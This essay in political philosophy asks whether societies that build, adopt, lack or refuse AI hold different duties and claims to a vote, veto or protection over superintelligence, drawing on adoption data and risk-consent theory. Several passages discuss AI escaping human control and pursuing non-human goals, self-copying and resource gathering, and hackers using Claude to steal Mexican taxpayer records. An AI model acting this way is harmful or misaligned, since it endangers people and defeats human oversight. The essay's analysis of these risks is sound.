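# Whether societies that adopt technology at different speeds have different obligations over transformative AI

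## Which societies build AI, which use it, and which do neither

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, diagnosing and programming. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Many countries use these systems without building them. Others want to use them but so far cannot, and a few communities refuse modern technology on principle. AI could affect all these societies by transforming the world economy or escaping human control. This raises practical questions in political philosophy about whether they have the same duties over AI and the same claim to a say in it, and whether one choice could fairly bind them all.

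Three terms in this debate are easily confused. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, which must be about as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition by doing most office work cheaply, without outdoing the best scientists. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, even if it is never used outside a laboratory. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change every few months.

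*Compute* is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run a model. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen among the open-weight model families. It also shows that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

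### Four positions

A *builder country* is one whose companies or state train frontier AI. The United States is the clearest example, and China is the other main one.

An *adopter country* uses advanced AI widely but does not train frontier models. In the United Arab Emirates, 73.3% of people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). The government wants AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, to deliver half of federal services within two years. The Emirates has also developed Falcon, a family of open-weight Arabic models, so the difference between adopters and builders is partly one of scale.

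Rwanda is a *latecomer country*, meaning one that wants advanced AI but lacks the electricity, connectivity, money or skills to use it widely. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, and the World Bank found that Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A published strategy is decent evidence that a country wants the technology, but not that it has the means to use it. About a third of people in low-income countries are online.

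The fourth position is that of the *abstaining community*, a group smaller than a state that chooses to limit or refuse modern technology, as the Old Order Amish of North America do.

Most statistics don't distinguish people who lack a technology from people who refuse it. A farmer who can't afford a phone and an Amish farmer who has refused one both count as offline. Their cases are nearly opposite when it comes to duty, because the first may have a claim to help and the second has a claim to be left alone. One rough test is to ask whether people would adopt the technology if obstacles such as cost were removed.

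Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the "Global North" and "Global South", its labels for richer and poorer economies. In the South, 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% have internet access, 48.2% have basic digital skills and 15.4% use generative AI. In the North, 70.1% have basic digital skills and 27.5% use generative AI. If these are nested shares of the population, about 39% of digitally skilled people in the North use AI, against 32% in the South. The North's rate of use is then nearly 80% higher across the whole population, but only a little over 20% higher among people with digital skills. The calculation is rough because the underlying data come from different years, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from lack of access or skills and relatively little from refusal.

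Some of what looks like refusal to use AI is also a reaction to its poor quality. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on a standard exam in Japanese in early tests, and GPT-4o later scored about 80%. The share of Japanese people using AI has since grown by a third in under a year. Microsoft thinks the better Japanese helped. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, and Microsoft has an interest in promoting this explanation. Attitudes to AI also differ between countries for other reasons.

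One country can contain all four groups. American companies train frontier models, and a third of working-age Americans use generative AI. Some rural households still have no usable broadband, and the Amish live in the same states as heavy users. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* broke down the national figure by state and county for the first time and found wide differences. The United States leads the world in building AI but ranked only 21st in using it. A country's position is therefore an average, and any duty that falls on the United States falls on Amish taxpayers as well as engineers in San Francisco.

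### How many people use AI

Microsoft's estimates are the newest that cover most countries. The first column below comes from its report for the first quarter of 2026. Figures for the second quarter come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*.

| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
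| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

China's usage rate was 16.4% in the first quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), so neither of the two main builders is among the heaviest users. The gap between North and South has grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's has hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.78.

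Microsoft bases the estimate on anonymised usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. But the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing, and only partly cover Apple devices, The Straits Times notes. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that a person counts as a user after a single visit to any of 19 tools, and that use in China is much higher in official Chinese statistics. Forsal.pl also objects to the labels, because "North" includes Singapore and the Emirates.

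Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists further gaps in Microsoft's estimates. Microsoft leaves out AI features inside other software, has thin data for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and assigns a regional average to some countries that have too little data of their own. We can't learn those countries' own positions from their figures.

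*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 135 governments regulate AI, puts the share of the world's population that has used generative AI much higher, at 53%. More people will have used a tool at some point than have used it this quarter, but I doubt that accounts for the whole difference.

About three quarters of humanity is online, so 53% would mean that seven in ten internet users, including children, had tried AI. An argument about duties should not depend on the exact value of either number.

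A single figure for the whole South obscures how little the poorest countries use AI. The World Bank reports that in April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures cover one product, so they miss people who use DeepSeek or another rival instead. They also understate the gap between the richest and poorest groups because they count only internet users, and few people in low-income countries are online. Adjusting for this widens the gap from about 35-fold to roughly 100-fold.

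Business surveys are far more encouraging. Fewer than 5% of firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI in 2022, but about 40% did by 2025, the same share as in the United States. These figures come from a World Bank survey that asked firms when they began using any AI technology, so a firm that tried a chatbot once counts the same as one that relies on AI. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees, so it left out the self-employed, who make up more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

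### Where the compute and the money are

Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). A site full of old servers counts as much as one full of the latest AI chips, so this share is only a loose guide to where anyone could train a frontier model.

Spending shows more clearly which societies build AI. The World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. Some of that money will go into buildings abroad, but American companies will decide where. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*).

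The four positions leave out an important group, the suppliers. The World Bank's list of leading AI companies includes chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. About half of the world's exports of products for building AI systems come from developing countries, led by China, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. A country that trains no frontier model can therefore still control something that builders need. If duties follow from the power to speed up or slow down frontier AI, the Netherlands may have heavier duties than its place among the adopters suggests.

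### Who is offline, and who can respond to an attack

In the same July speech, Guterres said "one-third of humanity" was offline. That roughly matches the older estimate, cited by Okolo and Raji, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, that 67% of people were online. The ITU has since raised its estimates. Its 2026 figures, reported in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026), are 6.3 billion people online (76%) and 2 billion offline, so the share offline is now closer to a quarter. Internet use passed 25% of the world's population in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026).

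Internet use varies widely by income and location. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The figure is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight of those offline have a signal where they live, and building more masts would do little for them. Price, lack of devices and lack of skills are more likely obstacles. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Being online is a weak test in any case, because it covers both an office worker with fibre and someone who shares a slow phone.

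People who never use AI can still be harmed by it. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to attack Mexican government agencies. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, the World Bank reports.

Countries differ greatly in their ability to deal with such attacks. One common yardstick is the computer security incident response team, a group of specialists who detect attacks and limit the damage. According to the World Bank, high-income countries host more than 500 teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. These figures, which come from a 2024 source, aren't directly comparable, because the second counts countries rather than teams and leaves out any country whose only teams are outside the forum.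 A UN official, citing the World Bank, has given the count as 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, which mistakes the six countries for six teams.

Even after the correction, about three quarters of low-income countries have no team in the forum. Membership also does not show that a country could cope with anything other than a cyberattack, such as a faulty medical model in its hospitals. Rules are a partial substitute where someone applies them. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a government had an active AI framework, and in 45% of cases in the Global South.

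### Arriving late and using little

Economic historians distinguish two meanings of "adopting technology at different speeds". One is how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and the other is how widely and intensively people use it once it has arrived.

The delay before lower-income countries adopt a new technology has shrunk. They took up the steam engine about 80 years after high-income countries, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. The World Bank draws these figures from work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. In their 2018 paper, "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?", they argue that although poor countries got each new technology after a shorter delay, incomes diverged because those countries used it less, relative to rich countries, than they had used earlier ones.

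AI seems to be following the same path, only faster. Internet use reached 3% of people in developing countries six years after it did in rich countries. For ChatGPT, the World Bank estimates that the delay was five months, though it counts internet addresses and devices and so counts some people twice. But 3% is a low threshold, and low-income countries were still far below that in April 2025. People can use a chatbot with a phone and a signal, but using AI to run a hospital or a tax office requires reliable power, digitised records and trained staff, which take a long time to put in place.

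So a latecomer usually won't reach the Emirates' current position just by waiting a few years. This affects what others might owe it. Ceasing to withhold a technology may be enough to fix a delay, but fixing low use takes power lines and schools, which cost far more and take decades to build.

### Three questions in one

Whether these societies have different obligations involves three questions. The first is who owes what, which depends partly on who creates the danger and who has the means to reduce it. The builders, and perhaps the suppliers, create more of the danger and have more means to reduce it than everyone else.

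People who contributed nothing to a problem can still have a stake in decisions about it, so who may decide is a separate question. The Mexican taxpayers had no part in building Claude, and most countries have so far had little say in negotiating the rules for AI. Low use of AI is not evidence of a low stake, and the stake may even be higher where nobody is available to respond when something goes wrong.

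A community can decline to use AI, and others can respect that by leaving it alone. But refusing AI, even with a right to do so, would not protect the community from the effects of a transformed economy or of an AI system beyond human control.

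## Whether societies put at risk can claim a vote, a veto or only protection

Most people would agree that somebody should have protected the Mexican taxpayers whose records hackers took with the help of Claude. Few would say that those taxpayers deserved a vote at Anthropic. Superintelligence could endanger everyone, so it matters a good deal more whether being at risk earns people protection or a part in the decision. One argument for a part in the decision runs as follows:

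1. Building superintelligence could gravely harm people in every society.
2. Anyone who makes a decision that could gravely harm people must give their interests proper weight.
3. People's interests get proper weight only if they, or representatives they have chosen, take part in the decision.
4. So people in every society are entitled to take part in the decision to build superintelligence.

The claim about harm is factual, and the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) defends it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He argues that engineers can in principle build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, and that they may do so soon. Unless they first learn to give it goals that suit humans, it may pursue other goals at our expense. He thinks the timing is the most debatable part of the argument.

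Hardly anyone denies that decision makers must give proper weight to the interests of people they could harm. The dispute is over whether this requires letting those people take part in the decision, through a vote or a veto. A *vote* counts alongside other people's votes and can lose. A *veto* lets a single refusal stop the project. *Protection* leaves the decision to others, who must consider the people at risk and not wrong them.

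### From Roman guardians to a world electorate

The *all-affected principle*, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, goes back to a Roman law of 531 about guardians. Guardians who shared responsibility for one child could end the arrangement only if all of them agreed, because "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Each guardian therefore had a veto. Medieval courts found such a rule hard to apply, since one person away on crusade could hold up a case indefinitely. In the thirteenth century, the English jurist Henry de Bracton required only that the court summon everyone concerned, who could then speak or stay away but could no longer block the outcome.

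The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that Dahl thought this very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing its problems. Two people in the same city may have different stakes in schools and in zoning, so each question might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. And a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl asked his readers not to dismiss the joke, and the philosopher Robert Goodin, in an essay that Bowman (2022) included in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary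 Problem*, thinks it troubled him.

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren argues that when stakes are unequal, a person's claim should be proportional to the essential interests they have at stake. With AI, the result depends on the danger. Extinction would kill everyone, which is about as close as a decision can come to affecting everyone similarly. A transformed economy would affect people very differently. It might ruin a call-centre worker and barely affect a pensioner in the same street.

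Goodin went much further than Dahl. Suppose a government must decide whether to license a new model. Licensing it would put translators abroad out of work, while refusing would leave patients abroad without a drug that the model would have helped to discover. If only the people whose lives the decision actually changes may vote, nobody can list the voters until the decision has been made. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains how Goodin got from this puzzle to a worldwide electorate. The list must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, and a government could always spend the same money or time on something else, for someone else. Goodin therefore concluded in 2007 that ideally nearly everyone on Earth would vote on "virtually everything", wherever the decision is made.

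In a later restatement, *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) concedes that his proposal may be politically impossible and that, given how little people care about strangers, it may even be morally undesirable to attempt.

Lagerspetz has two further objections. The first is that people took up the principle to learn where to draw the boundaries of a democracy, but on Goodin's reading there should ideally be none. When practical limits force us to draw some, the principle doesn't tell us where. If all humanity can't vote on something, it doesn't follow that a nation should decide it rather than a town. The second objection is to including too many people. Goodin thinks this does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with a real stake in a decision and a million with none, and points out that the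 million may well vote on prejudice. The Amish would have reason to worry about an electorate like that. Goodin can reply, as he does in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), that some matters should be private and others local, but he takes those limits from other principles.

If superintelligence could kill or impoverish people anywhere, Dahl's version of the principle already gives everyone a say over it. The case for a worldwide say therefore doesn't need Goodin's extension, and the absurdity of a global vote on rubbish collection doesn't count against it. Lagerspetz's tidied-up version is harder to apply because it covers people whose interests a decision is *likely* to affect significantly, and a 1% chance of death doesn't make death likely. But a stock example in this literature is a nuclear power station close to a border. The people on the other side surely have a stake in it, even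 though the reactor will probably never melt down.

### Votes for those who must obey

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a vote only to people who are subject to the resulting law. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution, when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to sit in the legislature. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, the Oxford political philosopher Miller (2020) explains that having to obey a law matters so much because laws backed by force give people some options and remove others, and whoever makes them could use them to dominate people. A vote gives some defence against that domination. Miller thinks that merely having interests at stake is different.

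On this view, the US Congress could license superintelligence without consulting anyone in Kenya, because the licence would not order Kenyans to do anything. But Kenya's government would have to enforce a worldwide ban on its own citizens, so Kenyans would have a better claim to a say over banning superintelligence than over building it, even though building it is what might kill them. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it fits poorly with Miller's reason for caring about obedience. A company that controlled a system capable of overpowering governments could dominate Kenyans more completely than any foreign law does, and so could the system itself if nobody controlled it.

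Fung and Gray take a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which improves the weather in some countries and brings worse storms to others. The harmed countries have no democratic way to stop him, so several send spies and one sends soldiers.

Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle isn't as restrictive as its supporters hope. Many states already claim the authority to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency or plans a terrorist attack, so the principle would give a great many foreigners a vote, at least on those laws. Miller replies that a law most people will never encounter doesn't shape their lives, and that states should mostly stop making laws that apply so far beyond their borders. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that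 the principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, with having to obey a law as one of several ways of being affected.

### Protection without a vote

Miller's more serious objection is to the idea that people's interests get proper weight only if they take part. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, and a good committee considers each of them fairly, but nobody thinks the candidates should sit on it. The same is true of the employees of firms bidding for a government contract. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) borrows an example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed out that rejected suitors get no say in whom someone marries, however much it hurts. In these cases, the fact that people are affected matters more to how a decision should be made than to who should make it.

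Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, ask why being affected should give anyone a right to inclusion. They find three answers in the literature, based on protecting people's interests, self-government and welfare. They add two of their own, equal relations and fairness, and argue that all five fail. Miller's article suggests a problem with the first, since a minority can take part and be outvoted, and its interests may end up no safer than before. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that we should either withhold belief in the principle or look for a reason that nobody has yet identified.

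The counterexamples don't fully apply to superintelligence, because a rejected suitor never had a right to the marriage he loses, while someone killed by an AI system had a right to her life. But this difference may not help the case for a vote. Pedestrians have a right not to be run over, and they would be foolish to trade it for one vote among millions on whether drivers may run them over. A vote is a poor substitute for a strong enough right, because the majority can outvote the person who holds it.

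Votes are more useful on questions that rights don't settle. Nobody has a right to a world free of risk, so somebody has to judge how much risk is tolerable and what would make it worth taking. Miller would usually leave this to decision makers who give everyone's interests due consideration, consulting those affected in some cases and, more rarely, including them in the decision. That works tolerably well for hiring, where a committee normally gains nothing by treating candidates unfairly. But an AI company judging whether its own product is safe enough has a fortune at stake, so outsiders have good reason to want more than its promise to consider their interests. Votes, courts and independent inspectors can all provide that, so the case for a vote is stronger where courts and inspectors are weak.

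Defenders of the all-affected principle have also become more flexible about what counts as a say. Fung and Gray include speaking at the United Nations, joining a protest, and even rules that oblige decision makers to review the effects on outsiders. In its most modest use, the principle holds only that when a decision badly affects people who have no influence over it, something may be wrong and is worth investigating. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, likewise keeps the principle but rejects a global electorate, preferring practical forms of participation and representation across borders. This flexibility makes the principle easier to accept, but it also brings it closer to Miller's position, since a duty to review the effects on outsiders is very nearly his due consideration.

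Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks the debate pays too much attention to individual decisions. Her example is a 1974 case in which the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to desegregate Detroit's schools together with those of its suburbs. The court wanted proof that particular decisions had caused the segregation across district lines, but much of it had built up as families, lenders and officials all responded to the same incentives. Danger from AI could build up in a similar way if each company releases a slightly more capable model because it expects its rivals to. A vote on any one release would then achieve little. People would need a say over the rules of the competition, and there would still be the problem of how countries might share that say.

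### Why nobody can ask everyone's permission

A veto needs a stronger premise than a vote does, namely that nobody may expose another person to serious risk without that person's consent. This is normal in medicine, where a surgeon has to ask for the patient's consent even when the operation is plainly a good idea.

Outside medicine, the same rule would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at risk, and every airliner could crash into houses. An airline would need the consent of millions of people, and one refusal would ground the plane. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines this "Paralysis Problem" and two ways of escaping it. The first counts only risks above a certain size as violations of anyone's rights, and the second lets people infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with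 both. One apparent problem with a threshold is that a thousand activities could each stay under it and together still make life dangerous.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defined full compensation as leaving someone no worse off than if the harm had never happened. He argued that compensation wouldn't justify every harm, because if people could assault each other freely as long as they paid, everyone would live in fear, including those who never got hurt. He also thought that a society that bans a risky activity may owe compensation to people disadvantaged by the ban, such as a person with epilepsy who is no longer allowed to drive.

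Compensation could in principle cover some harms that AI might cause, such as lost jobs or stolen data. It can't cover extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different replacement for consent. In his view, everyone starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition, because the pedestrian whom a lorry endangers also eats the food it delivers and may drive a car herself. A factory that poisons one town and sends all its profits to another does not meet it, however large the profits are.

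Other philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent. Followers of T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the rules that permit a risk. Some judge this *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, while others judge it *ex post*, by what happens to people. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the *ex ante* approach handles compensation badly. If a practice gave you good prospects, you seem to have little ground for complaint when it later injures you, but most of us think the victims of useful but risky activities are owed something. Prohibiting such activities would often mean giving up far too much, so Endörfer treats compensation as an important part of the compromise.

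### The taxi driver and the AI company

Häggström asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to open. If the driver offered to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, you would say no.

Häggström compares this with the choice Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences, and thinks they all give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver. In Altman's case nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers.

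The point about stakes is less clear than the other two, because a powerful AI model could also do far more good than saving five minutes. Rich and poor societies may reasonably differ on how much good would be enough. OpenAI did release GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence about the risk, since a driver who jumps the bridge at those odds gets across 99 times in 100.

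The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for taking a risk with everyone's life. Before it, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Those who studied the question thought this very unlikely, but their report ended by recommending further work. The test went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that more research was needed.

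The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in order to continue developing AI. His own is 2%. Häggström won't state his, but thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages and far above the level he would accept. His estimate of the risk is a judgement rather than a calculation, and he argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

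He also warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, although Häggström is wary of arithmetic that multiplies tiny probabilities by huge losses.

A more basic problem with using a Faust parameter as a guide to consent is that it measures only the risk one person would accept. Aaronson may accept a 2% risk for himself, but that doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on someone who would accept far less.

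Häggström agrees with Hansson that informed consent can't simply be moved from medicine to projects this large. Giving each person a veto would stop the projects, but an arrangement without one isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this exists at present.

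But elections are national, so if Americans chose a president who had promised to build superintelligence, only about 4% of humanity would have had the chance to agree. Häggström calls going ahead without democratic consent an injustice against all of us. An American election would remedy that injustice only for Americans, and people elsewhere, such as Dahl's friend in Latin America, would still have no vote.

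### A village that has never heard of superintelligence

Take a farming village of 300 people with no internet, where nobody has heard of superintelligence. About two billion people are offline, so there must be many places like it.

A veto would do these villagers little good, because they don't know the project exists. Treating their silence as refusal would block this and every other large project on Earth, while treating it as agreement would mean the veto doesn't protect them. Bracton's courts could at least send the crusader a summons, but nobody has notified the villagers.

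A vote is less drastic, but 300 votes among eight billion will practically never change a result. It would mostly serve to recognise the villagers as equals, and even that means less if they don't know what they are voting on. Goodin suggests guardians for people who can't speak for themselves, such as children and future generations. A guardian has to know what the people in their care need and be willing to put it first, which is why we normally choose family or close friends. An AI company's ethics board would struggle to do either. The villagers' own government is a more natural choice, but if they live in a low-income country, it probably hasn't published an AI strategy.

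The villagers also differ from future generations because they could authorise someone to speak for them, if somebody explained the issue. Lagerspetz argues that speaking for people is a form of participation only if they can authorise the speaker. So the villagers first have a claim to be told about the issue, because they can't use a vote without understanding it.

The villagers' claim to protection doesn't depend on what they know. A child who has never heard of lead still has a claim against whoever puts it in the paint. Hansson's test requires the risk to be part of a system that works to the villagers' advantage, and at the moment it is hard to see how it does. They face the same danger of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco and get very little from AI in return. This could change, because better seeds or medicines could reach them without an internet connection, but somebody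 would have to make that happen. Reducing the risk protects the villagers whether or not any benefits arrive.

### Whose agreement counts as "public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

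The statement doesn't specify which public it means. If it means the public of the country building the technology, a bare majority of Americans would be enough, or about 2% of humanity. If it means the whole world, two thirds in favour would look strong. But about three quarters of humanity is online, so if about 89% of internet users agreed, they could make up that majority without anyone in the village being asked. If it means strong support in every country, each society would have something close to a veto.

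A practical argument for the narrow reading is that a ban would depend above all on the American and Chinese governments, which pay more attention to their own people than to anyone else's. But loss of control would also endanger people in other countries, and if the gains went mostly to the builders, everyone else would be taking the risk for very little. That seems a good reason to read "public" widely, though a wide reading would make the condition much slower to meet, because people can't buy in to something they have never heard of.

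"Buy-in" is looser than consent. It doesn't require unanimity, so it avoids the Paralysis Problem, and convincing opinion polls might satisfy it without a vote.

The statement also requires public support for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. A signatory could defend this by saying that a ban merely leaves people where they are. Lagerspetz would probably be sympathetic, since he thinks it clear that only harms can give people a right to participate. Bengtson disagrees in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, arguing that the usual reasons for the principle apply just as well to people whom a decision would benefit. If that is right, patients hoping for a new treatment and latecomer countries hoping to grow richer also have a claim to a say over the ban.

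### Whether customers have already agreed

Even on the highest estimate, only 53% of humanity has ever tried generative AI, which is reason enough to doubt that the public has given its answer by using it.

Users have also agreed to very little. For consent to count, people have to know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. A student who asks a chatbot to check an essay accepts the terms of that product, not the dangers of a far more powerful system that the same company may build years later, and cancelling her subscription wouldn't protect her from that system. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of public involvement in AI and puts consumers on the lowest. Consumers can use the service and perhaps fill in a survey, but they have little influence over how the company develops it.

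Use may also matter because subscriptions help to pay for the next model. A heavy user who complains about the race to build superintelligence is in a slightly awkward position, because she has helped to fund it and has enjoyed some of the benefits. That might give her some responsibility for what happens, but contributing to a risk is different from consenting to it. The villagers haven't even contributed, and she can't consent for them, just as one passenger in the taxi can't accept the jump on behalf of the other two.

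## Why rich and poor societies may accept different levels of risk

A country where most people are poor might gain more from transformative AI than a comfortable one, and might sensibly accept more danger to get it. Similarly, two passengers in Häggström's taxi could give the driver different answers without either being reckless. Suppose one is going home, and the other is going to an operation that will save his life only if he arrives in the next few minutes. The jump is equally dangerous for both, but the second passenger has far more reason to want it. Whether a poor country has similar reason to accept more danger depends on how much AI would improve people's lives and whether the benefits would reach them at all.

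### Trading growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats the decision to use AI as a trade-off between growth and survival. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. If they survive, they keep the living standard they have reached.

Another year of AI is worth having if 10% more consumption outweighs the added chance of death. Jones compares the two by putting a value on a year of life. American estimates are around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. Jones shows that people should keep using AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of death. If the risk is 1%, they should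 stop when the ratio reaches 10, so Americans should use AI for some time. If the risk is 2%, the limit is 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures. Nobody knows the real risk, and changing it from 1% to 2% reverses the conclusion.

How long they should run it depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

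Here *c* is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln(c), and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, however much people consume. Jones counts being dead as zero and chooses ū so that a year of an average American life is worth six years of consumption.

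With γ at 1 and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

Jones's more detailed model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at launch. The break-even risk, below which the gamble is worth taking, is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare if AI goes well.

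| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a risk above 2.6%, because people who are already comfortable are close to the most well-being that wealth can provide. But halving the death rate raises the break-even risk to more than 25%, because it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and the second century is worth about as much as the first.

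*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gets a similar result from a model in which the danger builds up gradually. Once the model's equivalent of γ exceeds 1, the tolerable risk is very small however fast AI makes the economy grow. Both models rely on the same kind of utility function, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent models would. Neither model shows which value of γ describes people in Kenya or Sweden.

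### The same gamble in two societies

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for much higher living standards. He doesn't quantify this, but his formula makes it easy to do so. The following example is an illustration, not an estimate for any real country.

Let utility be 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption per person. This is Jones's function with γ set to 1 and average American consumption set to 1. In a rich society c is 1, and in a poor one it is 0.1, or about $4,000 a year. Each society accepts a probability of extinction *d* if (1 − *d*) times its utility after the gain exceeds its utility now.

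| Society and gain from AI | Consumption | Utility | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, tenfold gain | 1 to 10 | 6.00 to 8.30 | 28% |
| Poor, tenfold gain | 0.1 to 1 | 3.70 to 6.00 | 38% |
| Poor, 10% gain | 0.1 to 0.11 | 3.70 to 3.79 | 2.5% |

The tenfold gain adds 2.3 units of well-being in both societies. The poor society accepts more risk only because it has less to lose, 3.7 units rather than 6. This is an uncomfortable basis for policy, because a lower level of well-being doesn't make people's lives worth less to anyone deciding whether to endanger them.

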